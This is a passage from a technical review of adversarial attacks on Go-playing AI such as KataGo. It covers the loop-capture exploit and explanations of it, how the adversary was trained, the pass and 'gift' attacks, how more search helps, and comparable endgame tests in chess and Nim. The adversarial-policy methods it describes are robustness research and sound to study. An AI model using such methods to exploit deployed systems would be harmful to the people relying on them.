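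In such games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The capture ends the error because it removes the loop and leaves an ordinary position. Before that, most lines the search examines still contain the loop, so the network overrates the positions in them.

### Counting liberties around a loop

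David Wu, KataGo's author, has proposed an explanation. KataGo's network is convolutional, so information spreads only one point per layer, and the network needs many layers to count the liberties of a long group. Wu suggests that the network learns a simple method, in which running totals travel along the group in each direction. At every stone, it adds that stone's own liberties to the total arriving from one side and passes the result to the other.

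This works for any group shaped like a line or a tree, because the totals start at the ends of the branches and include each liberty once. A loop has no ends where the totals could start. Suppose Black's stones fill the 16 points along the edge of a five-by-five square. White occupies every point next to the group, inside and outside, except the point just inside the middle of each side, so Black has four liberties. A corner stone has no liberty of its own, so its count is the sum of the totals from its two neighbours.

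After eight layers, each total covers half the loop and contains two liberties, so the corner's count is four, which is correct. But the totals keep travelling, and after 16 layers each has gone round the whole loop and contains all four liberties, so the count is eight. If a white stone replaces the black one at the opposite corner, Black's other 15 stones form a bent line that still has four liberties, and the count stops at four.

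| Layers | Count in the closed loop | Count after replacing one corner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 40 | 20 | 4 |

A surrounded group with four liberties and no eyes may be in serious danger, whereas one with 20 would win almost any race to capture. An ordinary computer program avoids counting a liberty twice by marking each one as it counts. The network would have to keep track of where each part of a total came from, which takes more capacity and is harder to learn. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers cover the whole ring and such rings are very common in the training games.

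The real calculation is probably less literal than this example. Wang and colleagues mention that a hand-written routine already gives KataGo's network liberty counts. However, a race between two groups depends on how many moves each side needs to capture the other, which can exceed the number of liberties, for instance when a player must protect some stones before filling a liberty. The network has to compute this number of moves itself, and it could count the same moves repeatedly around a loop.

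KataGo also has a mechanism that gathers information from every point on the board within a single layer. The original AlphaZero design lacked this mechanism, which Wu describes adding in an interview for the *All Things Go* podcast, published in edited form by Go Magic. The resulting summary can help the network judge who is ahead, but it doesn't record which stones connect to which.

### False eyes that are real

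The usual test for false eyes, which checks the four diagonal points, can also fail on loops. A false eye typically lies between two parts of a group that have no other connection, so the owner has to fill it when the opponent threatens to capture one part. On a loop, the two parts are also connected around the rest of the loop, so the opponent can't capture one without the other. A group with two such eyes is alive even though both look false. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon, and Wu says it can fool people too at first.

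The diagonal test makes a living loop look dead, whereas counting the same liberties repeatedly makes a dying loop look safe. The network could make a similar counting error with eyes. If it adds up eyes along a group, as it may add up liberties, it could count a single eye on a loop as two, which is enough to make the group look safe.

### Edits that break the loop

In the discussion where Wu set out the hypothesis, one participant doubted that it fully explained the misjudgments, since KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has interior liberties. Wu replied that this was evidence for the hypothesis, because those problems contain no large loop. Wu had also edited many of the misjudged positions so that the surrounding group still enclosed the enemy stones but no longer linked back to itself. The misjudgment then disappeared, whether most of the liberties lay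 outside the group or were shared with the enclosed stones. Wu illustrated this with diagrams but gave no error rates.

Wang and colleagues made even smaller changes, opening the loop by changing the colour of one or two stones in a position they built by hand and in another from a game between a human and KataGo. The edits changed the score by at most one point and left the best move, the liberty counts and the life or death of every group the same. Yet many versions of KataGo's network gave very different evaluations before and after the edit. They used the network without search, so the difference comes from the evaluator alone.

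The network can still make the error when the loop is missing a stone. In some of the games Wang and colleagues examined, the loop had a gap that its owner could close, and they think the network probably already treats such a shape as a loop.

The adversary's training history suggests that loops are an extreme case of a wider weakness. When KataGo played without search, the partly trained adversary was beating it by attacking large groups with few liberties, which usually weren't loops. This attack almost never worked once KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues suspect that the captures came soon enough after the decisive mistake for a search of that size to foresee them. Loops took longer to capture after the mistake.

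### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for where in the network the two versions of a position begin to differ. Each layer they examined has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels changed over the entire board when a single stone broke the loop. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern.

The same channels stood out in several comparisons. They changed in the hand-built position too, and less strongly in a position where the loop was safe anyway. They did not change unusually when the experimenters changed a stone in a loop that was already broken. They also differed between the original network and a later version trained on loop positions.

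This makes it hard to attribute the error to an accidental feature of one position, but it doesn't show how the network arrives at the wrong answer. The later version's activations had begun to diverge from the original's by about layer 16 and had clearly diverged by layers 21 and 22, so Wang and colleagues caution that the channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause. The change covers points far from the group, so these channels may well encode a conclusion, such as which player is ahead, rather than a running count. Testing that would require altering the channels directly and seeing whether the evaluation changes, which Wang and colleagues left for later work.

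### Other programs make the same mistake

Wu ran test positions through Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, three Go programs trained by separate teams using AlphaZero's method. All three badly misjudged the loops, as KataGo did, so a fault in KataGo's code or one unlucky training run can't explain the error.

The adversary itself did much worse against these programs, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It had trained only against KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, so it repeatedly mispredicted these programs' replies. A program can share the misjudgment and still win because its style of play seldom leads to the position the attack needs. But Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, used the loop strategy to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

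### How rare the loops are

Wu estimates that large loops occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, excluding cases where the group is safe for other reasons. In top professional play, a notable case appears only every few years and usually makes the Go news. A counting method that fails only on loops would therefore give correct results in more than 99.9 percent of games, so training would do little to replace it. After KataGo's developers started a few tenths of a percent of its self-play training games from loop positions, its evaluations shifted markedly within two months, which also suggests that such positions had been much rarer before.

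Wu was more than 70 percent confident that a convolutional network combined with too little data explains the misjudgments, even if the details of the counting in this account are wrong.

Self-play can make rare loops even less informative. Both sides use the same network, so if it overrates the loop, the opponent has little reason to start filling the liberties. Unless the opponent attacks competently, the game can end without showing that the group was in danger, and the result recorded for training then confirms the wrong evaluation.

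### A transformer misjudges loops too

All the programs that had failed by then used convolutional networks. Wu said a transformer might do better or worse on loops, and knew of nobody who had tried one in Go. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a vision transformer in place of the convolutional layers.

Their network divides the board into patches of two by two points and has 16 layers. It takes the same inputs and produces the same kinds of output as KataGo's network. The team trained it entirely on games against itself, so it couldn't pick up the error by imitating a convolutional program. It reached roughly the level of top human professionals at 32,768 visits per move.

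The transformer program lost 2.5 percent of its games at 512 visits to the adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained against KataGo. That adversary is so weak in ordinary play that human amateurs beat it. A version trained further against the transformer program won most of its games against that program. Pelrine also beat the transformer program with a loop attack, in a game shown on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

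The appendices to the 2024 version of *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* report that the 16-layer transformer program was still highly vulnerable on 13×13 boards, where loops are shorter. This is evidence against the explanation that 16 layers are too few to follow a long loop across a full board. KataGo's convolutional network was vulnerable down to 12×12. The team also built a loop position by hand on an 11×11 board, and the transformer program misjudged it even after 512 visits.

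For comparison, the team trained a small convolutional network by self-play with the same settings. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and stayed that way. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat the convolutional network, so it wasn't exploiting a peculiarity of transformers. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests the transformer may be slightly more robust.

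In both networks, vulnerability increased with playing strength, but stronger networks may not be worse at judging loops. Wang and colleagues noticed that an early version of KataGo often escaped an attack on its large groups by making defensive moves that seemed unnecessary. A stronger program makes fewer such moves when it is far ahead, so it is less likely to save a group by accident.

### What the transformer result rules out

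*Adversarial policies in Go* concludes that convolutional networks are not the root cause. The experiment shows that a network without convolutions can misjudge loops, but it doesn't refute the idea of repeated counting. A transformer layer can compare any two points directly, but whether two distant stones belong to the same group depends on the stones between them. A transformer may therefore still follow a long group step by step, and could learn the same faulty way of adding up liberties. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the error.

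Architecture may still affect how often the error occurs. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) compares a purely convolutional network with a hybrid that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. Ju, Wu and colleagues trained both on a million games between strong human players and tested them on 24 games in which the adversary had drawn KataGo into a loop. The networks had to predict who would own each point at the end, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error on the loops was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid.

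A completely confident wrong answer has a squared error of 4, so a network would average 2.58 if it were confidently wrong about 65 percent of the time and exactly right otherwise. An average of 1.07 corresponds to 27 percent. Results were similar in actual games against the adversary. When a loop was already on the board at the start, the convolutional network lost 70 percent of its games and the hybrid lost 24 percent.

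The hybrid was also the stronger player overall, and Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost far more often once an adversary had trained specifically against it, so the hybrid's 24 percent may understate how vulnerable it is.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself may stop exploring and settle on a way of judging groups that fails badly on loops. But Ju and colleagues' convolutional network, trained on human games without self-play, also misjudged loops. Self-play may make the problem worse, but the problem can occur without it. Large loops are rare in both human and self-play games.

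Rarity can't be a complete explanation either, because a person usually understands loops after seeing a few examples. In a comment on the post *Beyond the Board*, written after the transformer result, Wu emphasized that networks learn a great deal about ordinary races between large groups but generalize too little of it to groups that form a loop. Loop positions also vary in many ways, including the size of the loop, the number and kind of its eyes, whether the enclosed group is alive, and how many liberties each group has. Each combination may need its own examples. This explanation, that deep networks generalize poorly from common cases to rare ones, is the broadest of those that Tseng and colleagues leave open.

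Nobody has yet traced the supposed count through a network's layers. In the discussion with Wu, a researcher who had studied the internals of Leela Zero's network said that one group had looked into liberty counting but hadn't got very far. In the undated *All Things Go* interview, Wu still says that people aren't entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

KataGo released its own transformer networks in 2026, which makes a larger test of the architecture question possible. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the networks misread complicated fights less often at about the same speed, but it gives no results for loops.

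## What more search does against attacks on loop-shaped groups

A long enough search has to reach the capture of a loop, so KataGo could play loops correctly despite its network's misjudgment if the search reaches the capture in time. Wang and colleagues tested this in matches with up to 10 million visits per move and on single positions with up to a billion visits.

### Training a program against one fixed opponent

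Wang and colleagues trained their adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. A self-play program learns from both sides of its games, but the adversary trained only on positions where it was its own turn to move, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The team could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use the network's weights.

The adversary's search also differs from KataGo's. On its own turns it chooses moves by the PUCT rule, but on KataGo's turns it samples a move from KataGo's policy network, which assumes that KataGo plays without search. A more accurate version runs a full KataGo search at each of those turns, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's visit count, so the team used it only in smaller experiments.

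The adversary's network started with random weights and would have learned little from losing every game to a strong player, so the team arranged its opponents in 28 stages. The adversary first played an early, weak KataGo network without search and moved on whenever it won more than half its games. Once it reached the strongest network, the team raised KataGo's search from 1 visit to 131,072, mostly by doubling it, and soon required the adversary to win 75 percent of its games to advance.

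The adversary's full training run took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, but less than 2 percent as many games, because each game against an opponent that searches heavily takes a lot of computing power. After using 4.7 percent of KataGo's training compute, the adversary won 65 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and after 7.6 percent it won 94 percent. KataGo's search therefore increased the computing power needed to find the attack, even at visit counts where it did little to stop the finished attack.

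### Match results

In the matches, the adversary searched with 600 visits per move. More visits did not help it and may have made it slightly worse. The table shows its results against KataGo as released, with the range of win rates compatible with each sample.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
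| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The last two rows cover only 50 games each. The fall from 97 percent is too large to be chance, but the difference between 41 and 36 wins could easily be, so the matches don't show that going from 1 million to 10 million visits helped. The longer search also ran on 1,024 parallel threads, compared with 10 for the shorter one, so that the games would finish in reasonable time. For a given number of visits, more threads usually mean weaker play, which may have offset part of the benefit.

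*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes judging whether a gain from search is large by comparing it with the gain that the same extra search brings a program against a copy of itself. Elo ratings allow a rough version of this comparison. The adversary's win rate of 97.3 percent at 4,096 visits corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, and its win rate of 72 percent at 10 million visits corresponds to a lead of about 165, so KataGo gained about 460 points against the adversary from the extra search.

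The same increase in search should help far more against ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues estimate that an older KataGo network gains about 830 points when its visits rise fiftyfold, from 1,600 to 80,000. If that rate continued, the increase to 10 million visits would add roughly 1,650 points. The rate probably falls at such high visit counts, so this estimate overstates the contrast, but the extra search seems to have helped much less against the loop attack than it normally does.

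Pelrine, the Go expert who beat Leela Zero with a loop attack, also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move, without computer help. By move 36, Pelrine had placed the group that KataGo's loop would enclose. By move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill the last gap in the loop. Pelrine had surrounded the loop by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when its stones in the loop could no longer escape.

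Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program then available on the KGS Go server, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Pelrine had no access to KataGo's policy network during these games, so the attack does not depend on predicting KataGo's exact replies.

Search had also failed to protect an earlier program. *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), by Timbers, Bard and colleagues, treats beating an opponent with a fixed strategy as a single-player learning problem. Their adversary likewise uses the opponent's policy in its own search. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90 percent of its games against a replica of AlphaZero without search, and 65 percent when the replica used 800 visits.

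Wang and colleagues' estimates of that replica's strength range from about the level of the 300th-best human player to slightly better than any human. The results are not evidence that 800 visits protected AlphaZero better than 4,096 protected KataGo, because the two adversaries were trained differently. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a learned adversary gives only a lower bound on how badly the best possible opponent could beat a program, and the 65 and 72 percent figures are both such bounds.

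### How many visits the deciding positions need

A match result combines many decisions, so Wang and colleagues also looked at single positions. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move and identified KataGo's last chance to win in each. The positions had to have fairly clear right and wrong moves, because in many others KataGo can postpone the decision by making a threat that the adversary must answer. The team then searched each position with more visits and recorded whether the search ranked a winning move first.

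Six further positions came from games in which the adversary captured the loop only three moves after KataGo's mistake. (Every stone counts as one move, so these are plies.)

| Visits | Solved, of ten deciding positions | Solved, of six short traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

The zeros in the first row follow from how the positions were selected, because KataGo had gone wrong in all of them at 1,600 visits. The rise after that is evidence that search helps, though it isn't perfectly steady. In one of the ten positions KataGo preferred a winning move at 50,000 visits, an indecisive move at 100,000, and a winning move again at 250,000. At 500,000 visits it still preferred a losing move in one position and an indecisive move in another. KataGo failed to solve the last of the six short traps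 at a million visits but solved it at 2.5 million.

These tests measure whether search corrects the choice of move, not whether it corrects the score. Search may choose a winning move because it has found the capture, or because the move also gains points or protects something else.

KataGo did much worse in positions produced by the finished adversary. The ten deciding positions came from an older version, which had trained only against opponents using up to 256 visits. The team took five random games that the finished adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits, found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won, and had KataGo search it with a billion visits. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. The team estimates that a billion visits is about a hundred times what programs use in typical computer tournaments.

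A search of a million visits had already failed on each of these five positions, so they are harder than average. With only five positions, a search of a billion visits that could solve 45 percent of such positions would still fail on all five about one time in twenty. However, the test does show that a search can still choose a losing move after a thousand times more visits, and that the steady improvement in the table can't be assumed to hold for positions from a stronger adversary.

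### How far away the capture is

The finished adversary may do better because KataGo has to search further ahead to see the danger. Wang and colleagues tested this by counting the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture of the loop. Their count assumed the fastest capture but included any delaying moves KataGo had played, since the search may have spent effort on those. They compared 25 randomly chosen wins by the older adversary against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 by the finished adversary against KataGo at 10 million visits.

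The capture came after an average of 6.36 moves in the first group and 8.36 in the second, a difference that would arise by chance about 1.4 percent of the time. Six of the 25 captures in the first group came after three moves, while every capture in the second took at least five. The positions in the second group were also more complicated, with more moves to consider.

One explanation is that the adversary learned to set deeper traps while training against opponents with more search. Another is selection, since a search of 10 million visits will escape many shallow traps and so lose mostly to deep ones, whatever the adversary has learned. The team argues that this effect can't be substantial because the adversary won about three quarters of the games. But removing the six shallowest traps, about a quarter of the first group, raises that group's average from 6.36 to 7.42. That closes about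 half of the gap, so selection could matter more than the team allows.

The adversary's training history is better evidence that it learned to set deeper traps. It was already building loops about halfway through training, but it did poorly against KataGo at 4,096 visits until near the end. The attacks that worked at that level seemed to need a capture at least three moves away, and many of its loops still allowed a quicker capture. It won consistently against opponents with more search only once it began to produce longer delays before the capture.

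Even two extra moves can make a large difference, because under PUCT each additional neglected move can enormously increase the number of visits needed. KataGo's network is unlikely to suggest moves that fill the liberties of a loop it evaluates as safe.

The number of moves to the capture does not determine how many visits a position needs, though. The six short traps, which had unusually quick captures, were no easier than the ten other positions from the same adversary. At 50,000 visits KataGo had solved two of the six and five of the ten. The visits needed for a capture three moves away ranged from at most 50,000 to more than a million. Samples this small could easily hide a weak relation, but the probability that the network gives each of the few critical moves presumably matters at least as much as how many there are.

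A capture near the limit of the search can also make the score unstable. *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, tracks KataGo's estimated winning chances in a game it played at 4,096 visits.

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its winning chances |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captured the loop at move 273. These swings came during a ko fight, in which the players contest a single point that each could keep recapturing. The rules forbid an immediate recapture, so a player first makes a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. Each threat and answer adds two moves before the loop can be captured, which may put the capture beyond the search's depth again. That would explain why KataGo's search seems to find the danger and then miss it.

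### Other reasons why KataGo might lose less often

KataGo's better results with more search don't prove that it judges loops better. Wang and colleagues discuss several other possible causes. The most important is that the adversary assumes KataGo plays without search, so it predicts KataGo's replies less accurately as KataGo searches more. The adversary may then leave a trapped loop uncaptured because it expects KataGo not to defend it, and KataGo defends it on the next move.

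This happened in the million-visit match. The adversary lost 9 of the 50 games, and Pelrine found that in 5 of those 9 it had reached a winning position and then let the loop-shaped group escape. The team had the adversary retry these five positions, this time predicting KataGo's moves with a real search. Ten simulated visits were enough to find the right move in two positions, 100 in three, 10,000 in four and 100,000 in all five. If the adversary had gone on to win those games, it would have won 46 of 50, or 92 percent instead of 82. So a good part of KataGo's apparent improvement at a million visits came from the adversary's mistakes.

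The adversary trained against KataGo at no more than 131,072 visits, so KataGo at 10 million visits plays in ways that were absent from that training. An adversary trained against 10 million visits might win more than 72 percent of its games, although producing the training games would take a huge amount of computation.

More search could also change KataGo's style so that it builds fewer loops. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who rarely eats poisonous mushrooms because they hate all mushrooms, but who is no better at recognising the poisonous ones. They examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits, and those games show no sign of such a change. In every one, KataGo had built a complete loop or one missing a single stone.

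The same ten games show how KataGo can survive without evaluating the danger correctly. In four, the adversary missed a chance to capture the loop, either at once or on its next turn with correct play. In the other six, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones or connected the loop to another group. Most of these moves would also make sense for a player who is far ahead and wants to finish the game safely.

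The position tests avoid all these difficulties because they start from a loop already on the board and don't require an adversary to predict anything. KataGo found more winning moves as its visits rose, so Wang and colleagues conclude that search improves its play against the attack and is a practical tool for making programs more robust. They also conclude that search can't solve the problem alone without revolutionary progress in hardware. The evidence supports both conclusions, although the first rests on 16 positions from the older adversary, and the matches alone would have exaggerated the benefit.

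### Blind spots that a little search removes

Before the loop attack, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo in a much simpler way. Training it took only 0.13 percent of the effort used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo was dominant. KataGo then passed, apparently treating those stones as dead, and the adversary ended the game by passing too.

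Human players would agree to remove the dead stones before counting. The computer rules used in these games don't allow that, so an area containing the adversary's stones didn't count as KataGo's territory. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network always gave it a winning chance above 99.5 percent and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86 points.

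The network's error is as extreme here as it is with loops, but a small search corrects it because two passes end the game, which puts the exact result only two plies away. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent when KataGo used 8 visits. When the adversary predicted KataGo's search accurately, it still won 88 percent of games at 8 visits, but only 8 percent at 16. At 32 visits the trick no longer worked. This adversary had trained only against KataGo without search, but even with more training, the game would still end at the second pass.

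Even crude attacks succeeded against the network without search. A program that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45 percent of its games as White. An earlier KataGo network, though strong in normal games, lost every game to a program that moved completely at random. Four visits per move were enough to make these attacks largely ineffective.

A later attack still worked when KataGo searched more. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes an adversary trained against a December 2023 version of KataGo, which had already been trained on loop positions. The adversary won 91 percent of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, using a trick that didn't involve a loop. The researchers call this the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

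KataGo adds a stone to one that it already has inside the adversary's area, and the adversary captures both by playing a single stone. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but this would restore the board to how it looked before KataGo added its stone, and most Go rule sets forbid repeating an earlier position. The adversary therefore gets another turn, which it uses to complete a second eye and bring a dead group back to life. Without the rule, the adversary would gain nothing from KataGo's extra stone. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

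*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times until, at move 344, it was a mistake. The adversary captured the stones at move 345, KataGo could not legally recapture, and the adversary completed its second eye at move 347. KataGo still seemed ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board, starting at move 366, and lost.

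The damage is complete three moves after the gift and leaves an ordinary living group that the network can judge correctly, so more search should help. Tseng and colleagues report that the attack does transfer poorly to high visit counts. Even small increases in visits disrupted the adversary's training. Going directly from 4 to 8 visits cut its win rate so sharply that the researchers had to add intermediate stages. Later, moving from 128 to 256 visits too early stopped its progress until they reversed the change.

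Pelrine reproduced the gift attack when KataGo played with 1 visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The right shapes were easy to set up, but KataGo didn't give away the stones. The researchers suspect that the attacker also has to keep the rest of the board balanced, so that KataGo's search finds no better move elsewhere yet doesn't explore the gift deeply enough to find what follows. That becomes harder to arrange as the visits increase.

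Since the gift adversary trained only up to 512 visits, its decline beyond that point may partly reflect the limits of its training. But the loop adversary still won most of its games at 10 million visits, about 76 times the most it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues also found that extra search helped KataGo against the gift attack at about the same rate as it helps KataGo against itself, but helped more slowly against the strongest loop attacks on retrained networks.

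## Tests on solved endgames, Nim, ladders and mirrored positions

The result of a match against an adversary depends on the adversary's skill as well as the program's errors. Researchers can avoid this by testing the program on positions that a computer can solve exactly, or on pairs of positions that must have the same value. Some of these tests cover millions of positions, so they measure how errors fall as search increases much more precisely than matches do.

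### Chess endings with three to five pieces

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compared Leela's moves with endgame tablebases. (This is the computer scientist Martin Müller, not the Müller who wrote about the Petrosian–Hazai game.) The paper covers three kinds of ending with three pieces and six kinds with four, counting kings. A mistake is a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, and Leela chose one move in every position where a mistake was possible. A slow win counts as correct, so the test measures whether search corrects the move, not the score.

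Without search, Leela's strong network made 5 mistakes in about 54,000 three-piece positions, and with a 400-visit search it made none. The table gives the number of mistakes in four-piece positions, as reported in Haque's 2021 thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*.

| Ending (each side also has its king) | Positions | No search | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
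| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
| Total | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 |

A search of 400 visits removed 98.5 percent of the network's mistakes, and a search of 1,600 visits removed seven eighths of the rest. Search corrected errors even in drawn positions, which are rare in the queen-against-rook ending. Leela misplayed 2 percent of these positions without search and only one of them at 1,600 visits.

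Search helped much less when Haque and colleagues tested a weak network, which had received only 60 training updates. It made about 2.06 million mistakes without search, 172,000 at 400 visits and 80,000 at 1,600, so quadrupling the visits from 400 removed only about half of the remaining mistakes. Even at 1,600 visits, the weak network made more mistakes than the strong one made without search.

Mistakes also became more common with a fifth piece. Haque sampled 1 percent of the positions in the queen and rook against queen ending, which left 830,716 usable positions. The strong network chose wrongly in 1.86 percent of them without search, 0.086 percent at 400 visits and 0.028 percent at 1,600 visits.

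With 400 visits, Leela made mistakes only when mate was far away, but beyond a certain distance the error rate had no simple relation to distance. In the longest win of the five-piece ending, with mate 131 plies away, the network's top choice before any search was a winning move, and search didn't change it. Without search, the network did worst at distances from mate that are rare in the tablebase, even when those distances were short. This suggests that it had learned rare cases less well, but Haque didn't count how often these cases had occurred in Leela's training games.

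### When search overrules a correct choice

In a few positions the network ranked the right move first, but the search replaced it with a wrong one. One is a race with a single pawn on each side, where advancing White's pawn wins and a king move only draws. The network gave the pawn move a slightly higher prior but a slightly lower value, and every search up to 1,600 visits chose the king move.

After the pawn move, both sides promote to a queen, and on the 15th ply White gives a check that wins Black's queen. The network scored the earlier positions in this line close to a draw and scored those after the check above 0.99, an almost certain win. The search began to reach these later positions at about 2,200 visits and switched to the pawn move at 2,700.

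In a position from the five-piece ending, the correction took much longer. The search chose a winning move for its first 36 visits, then preferred drawing moves until it had made 80,187 visits. Haque explains that the prior matters less as visits accumulate, so the choice depends increasingly on the average value below each move. If the network misjudges most of the positions below the right move, a search can do worse than the network alone. Nguyen and Ramanujan had left open whether more visits can make Monte Carlo search worse in real games. In these tests, more visits did make it worse in individual positions, although the total number of mistakes kept falling.

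### Stockfish on the same kind of test

Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two engines on endings with up to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish 15.1 made mistakes in 1.47 percent of the won positions and 1.67 percent of the drawn ones, against 1.32 and 1.07 percent for Leela. They set both engines to an Elo rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's strength setting offered. That setting makes Stockfish sometimes choose weaker moves, so some of its mistakes may not come from its evaluator.

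Stockfish's mistakes in one ending, queen and rook against a lone pawn, look like a blind spot. Its error rate was about 0.39 percent when White was attacking the pawn and 0.08 percent when it wasn't, whereas in nearly all the other endings with a black pawn, an attack on the pawn made mistakes less likely. Sadmine and colleagues did not repeat the test of this ending with search.

Leela and Stockfish both made far fewer mistakes when they searched 400 positions in a few four-piece endings. The gap between them narrowed, though Leela was still ahead. But 400 positions is a tiny search for Stockfish, which needs to search far more positions than Leela to play equally well.

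### Go endgames decided by half a point

Extra search removed errors less reliably in Go. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo on 22 endgame puzzles by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In these puzzles, most of the board is settled and the players contest several small, independent areas. White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. An exact solver can find the right moves by analysing each area separately and combining the results.

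KataGo's strong network chose a winning move in 58 percent of the puzzles without search and 74 percent with 100 visits. Husna and Müller then doubled the visits ten times, to 102,400. A weaker network's success rate rose steadily to about 60 percent, while the strong network's rose at first and then started to fall. Part of this fall could be chance, because there were only 22 puzzles and each one changes the rate by 4.5 percentage points.

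In one puzzle, only a single move wins, but after 25,600 visits KataGo was spending nearly all further visits on a losing move. It estimated its winning chances at below 40 percent for every move it considered. In another puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It also gave losing moves high winning chances, so it could hardly distinguish them from winning ones.

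Husna and Müller found that KataGo often prefers a simple capture to a slightly more valuable move in a long corridor of territory. When half a point decides the game, this small error reverses the result. Search has trouble correcting it because the players can take the independent areas in many orders. Ten areas allow 3.6 million orders, while the solver needs to analyse each area only once.

These errors matter less later in the endgame, when positions are simpler. KataGo with 500 visits per move kept the win in 90.8 percent of games played against the solver, when the games started from positions along the solver's winning lines in some of the puzzles.

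### Why Nim gives a network no partial clue

Nim is a much simpler game in which the outcome also depends on an exact combination of independent parts. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find out who is winning, write each heap in binary. With heaps of 1, 2 and 3:

| Heap | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
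| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of 1s in the column | 2 | 2 |

The player to move loses against correct play exactly when every column contains an even number of 1s, as both columns do here. Any move from such a position makes at least one column odd, and the opponent can always make them all even again. Whether a count is even or odd is called its parity.

Suppose that each heap holds between 0 and 7 counters and that the third heap is hidden. For every pair of visible heaps, exactly one of the eight possible hidden sizes makes the position a loss. That size is 3 if the visible heaps are 1 and 2, 3 if they are 5 and 6, and 0 if they are 4 and 4. Seeing two of the three heaps therefore gives no information about the result. In chess, by contrast, seeing an extra queen on one half of the board is good evidence about who is winning.

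A network therefore can't gradually refine a rough estimate of who is ahead, and neighbouring positions don't help either. In Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5, taking two counters from the heap of 3 is the only one of twelve legal moves that wins. In earlier experiments on artificial games, search did worst when neighbouring positions had unrelated values or when nearly every move gave up a win.

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) used AlphaZero's method to train programs on Nim boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The six-heap board adds a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board adds heaps of 11 and 13. The trained networks correctly predicted the winner in about 90 percent of five-heap positions, just over 60 percent of six-heap positions and about 50 percent of seven-heap positions.

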